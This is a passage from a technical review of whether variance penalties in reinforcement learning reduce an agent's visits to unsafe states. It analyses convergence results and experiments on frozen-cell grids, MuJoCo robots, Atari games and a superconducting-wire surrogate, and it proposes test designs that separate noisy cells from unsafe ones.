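as p increases. An agent that starts by choosing at random has p = 2/3, where this rate is about 62. Following the gradient therefore raises p, and as p rises the rate only gets larger. The agent ends up entering U in every run, with a variance of 100. Without the penalty, it would have learned to take the safe action every time, with a variance of zero. In both cases the gradient tends to zero, as in Tamar and Mannor's theorem.

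With the incomplete update of Jain and colleagues, the agent would choose the safe action here, because the update leaves out the variance that comes from the agent's own choice among the three actions.

The proof for global optima works for any penalised quantity, not just variance, which suggests another way the method of Panda and colleagues could reduce visits. If u settled at some positive constant in U and at zero everywhere else, the penalty would be proportional to the discounted number of steps in U, not counting the first step of the run. The best penalised policy would then have a mean discounted count no higher than the best unpenalised policy's. This would support the learning claim for visit counts without using the variance of the return, though p could still rise. However, the convergence theorems don't show that u settles at these values, and random transitions can make it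 positive in safe states too.

#### Visits during training

None of the four convergence results establishes how long training takes. Panda and colleagues say that finite-sample rates, which would bound the error after a given amount of data, are difficult to derive for their method because the variance estimates depend on the whole training history. They credit Sangadi, Prashanth and Jagannathan (2024) with finite-sample bounds for another mean-variance actor-critic method. Such bounds can show how quickly an algorithm approaches a stationary point, but further proofs would be needed to show that this leads to fewer visits to unsafe states.

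Convergence can also require visits to unsafe states. The Q-learning proof by Panda and colleagues assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, including the states in U and the actions that lead there. Their grid experiments allow up to 1,000 training runs of 500 steps each. If exploration led into U on one step in a thousand, the agent would visit U up to about 500 times during training, even if the final policy never entered it.

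## Experiments that measure variance and visits together

The convergence theorems don't show that a variance penalty reduces unsafe visits, so evidence for the learning claim has to come from experiments. A good test would train agents with and without the penalty, then report both the variance of the return and how often each agent enters U. Few experiments report both measures, and most of those use a grid with a patch of noisy cells.

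### Grids with frozen cells

Jain and colleagues' 2018 paper on Safe Option-Critic uses a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Reaching the goal earns 50, stepping onto a frozen cell earns a random amount between −15 and 15, and every other move earns 0. They trained 200 penalised agents (λ = 0.05) and 200 unpenalised agents for 600 runs each. The penalised agents' returns varied less.

The paper reports visits only as a map, shaded by how often agents visited each cell in 80 test trials. The unpenalised agents used both hallways about equally, while the penalised ones favoured the hallway without frozen cells. The map covers only testing, although the paper defines safety as fewer visits during learning.

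The method penalises only the first error of each run. It probably still works here because runs start in random cells, so over many runs the penalty reaches every cell next to the ice.

The two kinds of agent also differed in more than the penalty, because Jain and colleagues tuned them separately. The critic's step size was 0.5 with the penalty and 0.1 without it, and the step size for learning when to end an option differed by a factor of ten. Some of the difference in visits could therefore come from faster learning.

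The four-room experiment in the 2021 actor-critic paper is cleaner because the penalised and unpenalised agents have the same step sizes. Jain and colleagues use the normally distributed ice rewards described earlier and map the visits over 10,000 runs of the trained policies. With λ = 0.015, the agent takes the lower hallway and avoids the ice. Much larger values of λ worsen its performance, which they attribute to reduced exploration.

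The same paper tests an off-policy version, which learns from data collected by a different policy that picks every action with equal probability. The final policy again avoids the noisy cells, but the penalty can't reduce visits during training, because the same random policy collects the data with or without it.

Panda and colleagues compared four actor-critic agents on a 12 × 12 grid with a frozen zone in the middle. One had no penalty, one used the 2021 method, and the other two used the paper's own estimators, random scaling and the bootstrap. They trained ten agents of each kind and mapped 98 test runs per agent. The unpenalised agents often crossed the frozen zone. Agents using the 2021 method mostly went around it along the bottom of the grid, on longer and more variable paths. Agents using the two new estimators avoided it almost completely.

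The researchers chose λ separately for each method, which makes sense because λ multiplies a different quantity in each. From seven candidates, they took the value with the lowest return variance among those that reduced the mean return by at most 5%. This gave 0.002 for the 2021 method, 0.01 for random scaling and 0.005 for the bootstrap. But the 5% rule also sets a lower limit on the mean return, which helps to exclude policies that fail reliably. The results therefore support the penalty combined with that rule, and a large penalty alone might give different results.

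None of these maps gives the visit probability p, because they show counts of steps rather than runs, but p could have been estimated from the recorded runs. If none of the 980 test runs for one method had entered the frozen zone, the average p of its ten policies would be below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. For the 10,000 runs in the 2021 paper, the limit would be 0.03%.

### Visits inferred from the variance

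Panda and colleagues report their largest reduction in variance on the grid in separate experiments with Q-learning. With random scaling and λ = 0.1, the return variance settles at about 500, compared with about 3,000 at λ = 0. The mean return stays at roughly 35 to 40 in both cases.

The maps don't cover these agents, but the formula σ² = vD + W gives an estimate of their visits. Without the noise, a run returns between 0 and 50, so W is at most 25² = 625. Noise from the frozen zone must account for at least 2,375 of the unpenalised agents' variance and at most 500 of the penalised agents'. Because v is the same for both, the discounted visit count D fell by at least 79%.

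This estimate assumes that the agent's moves within a run don't depend on the noise, which is only approximately true while the Q-values are still changing. It also gives little information about p, since D could fall this far if the agent entered the zone just as often but left sooner.

Panda and colleagues similarly infer that larger bootstrap penalties suppress visits to the frozen region early in training, but they show only learning curves for the return and its variance and don't report how many visits occurred.

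In a continuous version of the task, the frozen zone is a circular puddle. The new methods reduce the return variance by 40–50% in this version, and the published sample paths go around the puddle. Those paths are unrepresentative if the agents sometimes enter it. If they never do, the remaining variance, at least half of the original, must have another source, such as differences in path length. Panda and colleagues attribute the smaller reduction to errors in the approximate value estimates, which weaken the variance signal. That explanation is compatible with some remaining visits, but only a count could show whether they occur.

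### Noisy regions for simulated robots

*An Alternative to Variance* (2023) adds a noisy region to MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used to test learning algorithms on robots. The robot's horizontal position defines the region. The paper reports the percentage of time steps that each agent spends there, which corresponds to the visit count, not to p.

The paper proposes penalising the Gini deviation, which is half the average absolute difference between the returns of two independent runs. Agents trained this way earned more and spent less time in the noisy region than agents trained with a penalty on return variance. Where the variance methods learned to avoid the region, the Gini method's returns were at least about as consistent, even when measured by variance. A method that penalises the variance of each step's reward also avoided noise tied to a location, but it failed in tasks where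 the risk depended on distance.

*Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) extends the comparison to more penalties and reports how often each agent stays out of the noisy region. In one task, every penalty except variance and semivariance kept the agent out more often than PPO without a penalty did. The interquantile range, the distance between a high and a low quantile of the return, worked best in that task. Across all the tasks, the Gini deviation and a deviation measure based on CVaR were the most reliable penalties.

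This result goes against the learning claim in an environment that should favour it, because a variance penalty should steer the agent away from the noisy region. It doesn't refute the comparison claim, because using the standard deviation instead did beat PPO in that task, and the two measures rank policies by spread in the same order. The failure therefore probably comes from the training process or from how the penalty trades off against the mean. One possible cause is that squaring lets a few extreme returns dominate the estimated gradient. The standard deviation wasn't reliable either, since its avoidance rate fluctuated during training in another task.

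### Tasks without an unsafe set

The 2018 and 2021 papers and the paper by Panda and colleagues also test their methods on tasks where no states are marked as unsafe. These experiments can show whether the penalty reduces variance, but they don't measure visits to unsafe states.

In 2018, Jain and colleagues trained agents on three Atari games. The table gives the average score over 100 games, with the standard deviation in brackets.

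| λ | MsPacman | Amidar | Qbert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,285 (757) | 761 (204) | 16,881 (6,107) |
| 0.05 | 2,481 (909) | 569 (159) | 17,642 (3,347) |
| 0.10 | 2,711 (599) | 925 (212) | 14,490 (5,962) |
| 0.15 | 2,056 (468) | 781 (169) | 1,478 (962) |
| 0.25 | 2,290 (855) | 459 (108) | 298 (134) |

The paper emphasises that a moderate penalty raised the average score in every game. However, in three of the twelve penalised cases, the standard deviation was higher than without a penalty. The most consistent Qbert agent was also the worst, with less than 2% of the unpenalised agent's score. It is an example of the reliable failure described earlier, and a designer who looked only at the standard deviation would choose it.

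According to the paper, the variability in MsPacman rewards comes from collecting the diamonds in the corners, which are worth points. An agent that avoided the diamonds would have steadier scores but wouldn't necessarily be safer.

The same paper includes a task in which an agent balances a pole on a cart and earns a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. With λ = 0.25, returns varied less and learning was faster. A fallen pole would be a natural choice for U, but the paper reports only returns.

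Jain and colleagues (2021) also add their penalty to PPO on three MuJoCo robots without any noisy region. Over 100 test runs per policy, return variance fell by 93% on HalfCheetah, 39% on Hopper and 24% on Walker2d. Mean return fell by 12%, 16% and 14%, respectively. Hopper and Walker2d can fall over, which ends the run. Lower returns with less variance could mean that the robot moves more carefully or that it falls at about the same point every time, and the mean and variance alone can't distinguish between these.

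#### Superconducting wire

Panda and colleagues apply their method to the manufacture of superconducting wire. The agent adjusts the current and voltage of a heater, and its reward depends on the critical current, the most current the wire can carry without resistance. The agent acts in a surrogate, a regression model fitted to 58,240 measurements from 970 minutes of production, and never controls the production line itself. They describe the experiment as a test on real industrial data. They also add noise that increases when the heater approaches its limits or changes quickly.

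With random scaling and λ = 0.01, the standard deviation of the critical current late in the run fell from 55.4 to 14.1 amperes, and the standard deviation of the return fell 63%, from 6.78 to 2.52. The average of the worst 10% of returns rose slightly, from 50.8 to 52.6, but the mean critical current fell from 339.7 to 318.3 amperes.

The 63% reduction depends on the choice of baseline. The paper reports a second set of agents with λ = 0, trained alongside the bootstrap method. Without a penalty, the two methods should be the same algorithm, yet the second baseline has a standard deviation of only 4.48. The reduction from 4.48 to 2.52 is 44%.

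Whether the steadier process is safer depends on what counts as unsafe. Suppose two processes produce wire with normally distributed critical currents, one with a mean of 340 amperes and a standard deviation of 55, the other with a mean of 318 and a standard deviation of 14. These values resemble the reported ones, although the reported means cover the whole run and the standard deviations only its last part. If wire below 300 amperes is defective, the steadier process produces fewer defects, about 10% against 23%. If the limit is 320 amperes, the steadier process produces more, about 56% against 36%.

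### Standard safety benchmarks

Recent papers on standard safety benchmarks usually report the mean return and the mean cost per run instead. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, does this on Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with safety costs, using a cost limit of 25. The mean return doesn't measure variance, and the mean cost, like a mean visit count, doesn't determine p.

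*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) limits the CVaR of constraint violations, rather than their mean, on the same benchmark. This controls the worst violations directly, so it doesn't test whether lowering the variance of the return would have reduced them.

*Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports both the spread of returns and the rate of catastrophes in a driving simulator. It adds a vision-language model, which processes images and text, to an existing safe learning algorithm. At the hardest level, typical returns were similar with and without the addition, but the spread differed, and a few agents with the vision-language model performed extremely badly. The addition did not clearly reduce the catastrophe rate at that level.

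However, this is the spread between separately trained agents. If each of ten agents earned the same return in every run, each agent's return would have zero variance, even if returns differed widely between agents. The method also has no variance penalty, so the experiment can't show what such a penalty would do.

The Canary benchmarks involve both a variance and a violation rate, but the variance is of the cost return, and Canary also limits that return's mean.

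### A link built into the design

In the frozen grids and the puddle worlds, unsafe cells have the same mean reward as safe ones and differ only in how noisy the reward is. Jain and colleagues choose equal means so that an agent that maximises the mean return has no reason to avoid the ice. Panda and colleagues add that the source of the variance is known in advance, so one can check that the agent avoids the right region. They reject MuJoCo as a main test because it mixes several kinds of uncertainty.

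This is a sensible way to test whether an algorithm reduces variance, but a poor way to test whether reducing variance makes an agent safer, because the design largely determines the result. When noise in U is the main source of variance, an agent can lower its variance substantially only by spending less time in U. The robot experiments with noisy regions build in the same link, though they also show that an algorithm can fail to exploit it.

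Choosing the unsafe cells and the noisy cells independently would make for a more informative test. If mean rewards and route lengths are equal, the formula predicts the following.

| | Unsafe cells are noisy | Unsafe cells are quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe cells are quiet** | The penalty favours the safe route (the published tests) | The penalty favours neither route |
| **Safe cells are noisy** | The penalty favours the less noisy route | The penalty favours the unsafe route |

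A small change to the 2021 grid produces the bottom right case. Suppose two routes to the goal both take ten moves, and the agent's moves always succeed. On the safe route, the fourth to seventh moves enter cells whose rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 8. The other route crosses U, where the reward is always 0. With γ = 0.99, both routes have a mean return of about 45.7, but the variance is about 234 on the safe route and 0 on the unsafe one. At λ = 0.015, the value from the 2021 experiment, the variance penalty on the safe route is about 3.5. The agent would therefore enter U in every run, even if the unsafe route were seven moves longer.

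Real accidents usually lower the return, so a fair test should also vary the mean reward in U. Suppose both routes take ten moves again, and entering U on the fourth move lowers the return by a fixed 5. An agent without a penalty now takes the safe route, and so does one with λ = 0.015. Once λ exceeds about 0.021, the agent switches to the unsafe route. An experiment with several values of λ could check this prediction if it reported p and the mean and variance of the return for each value.
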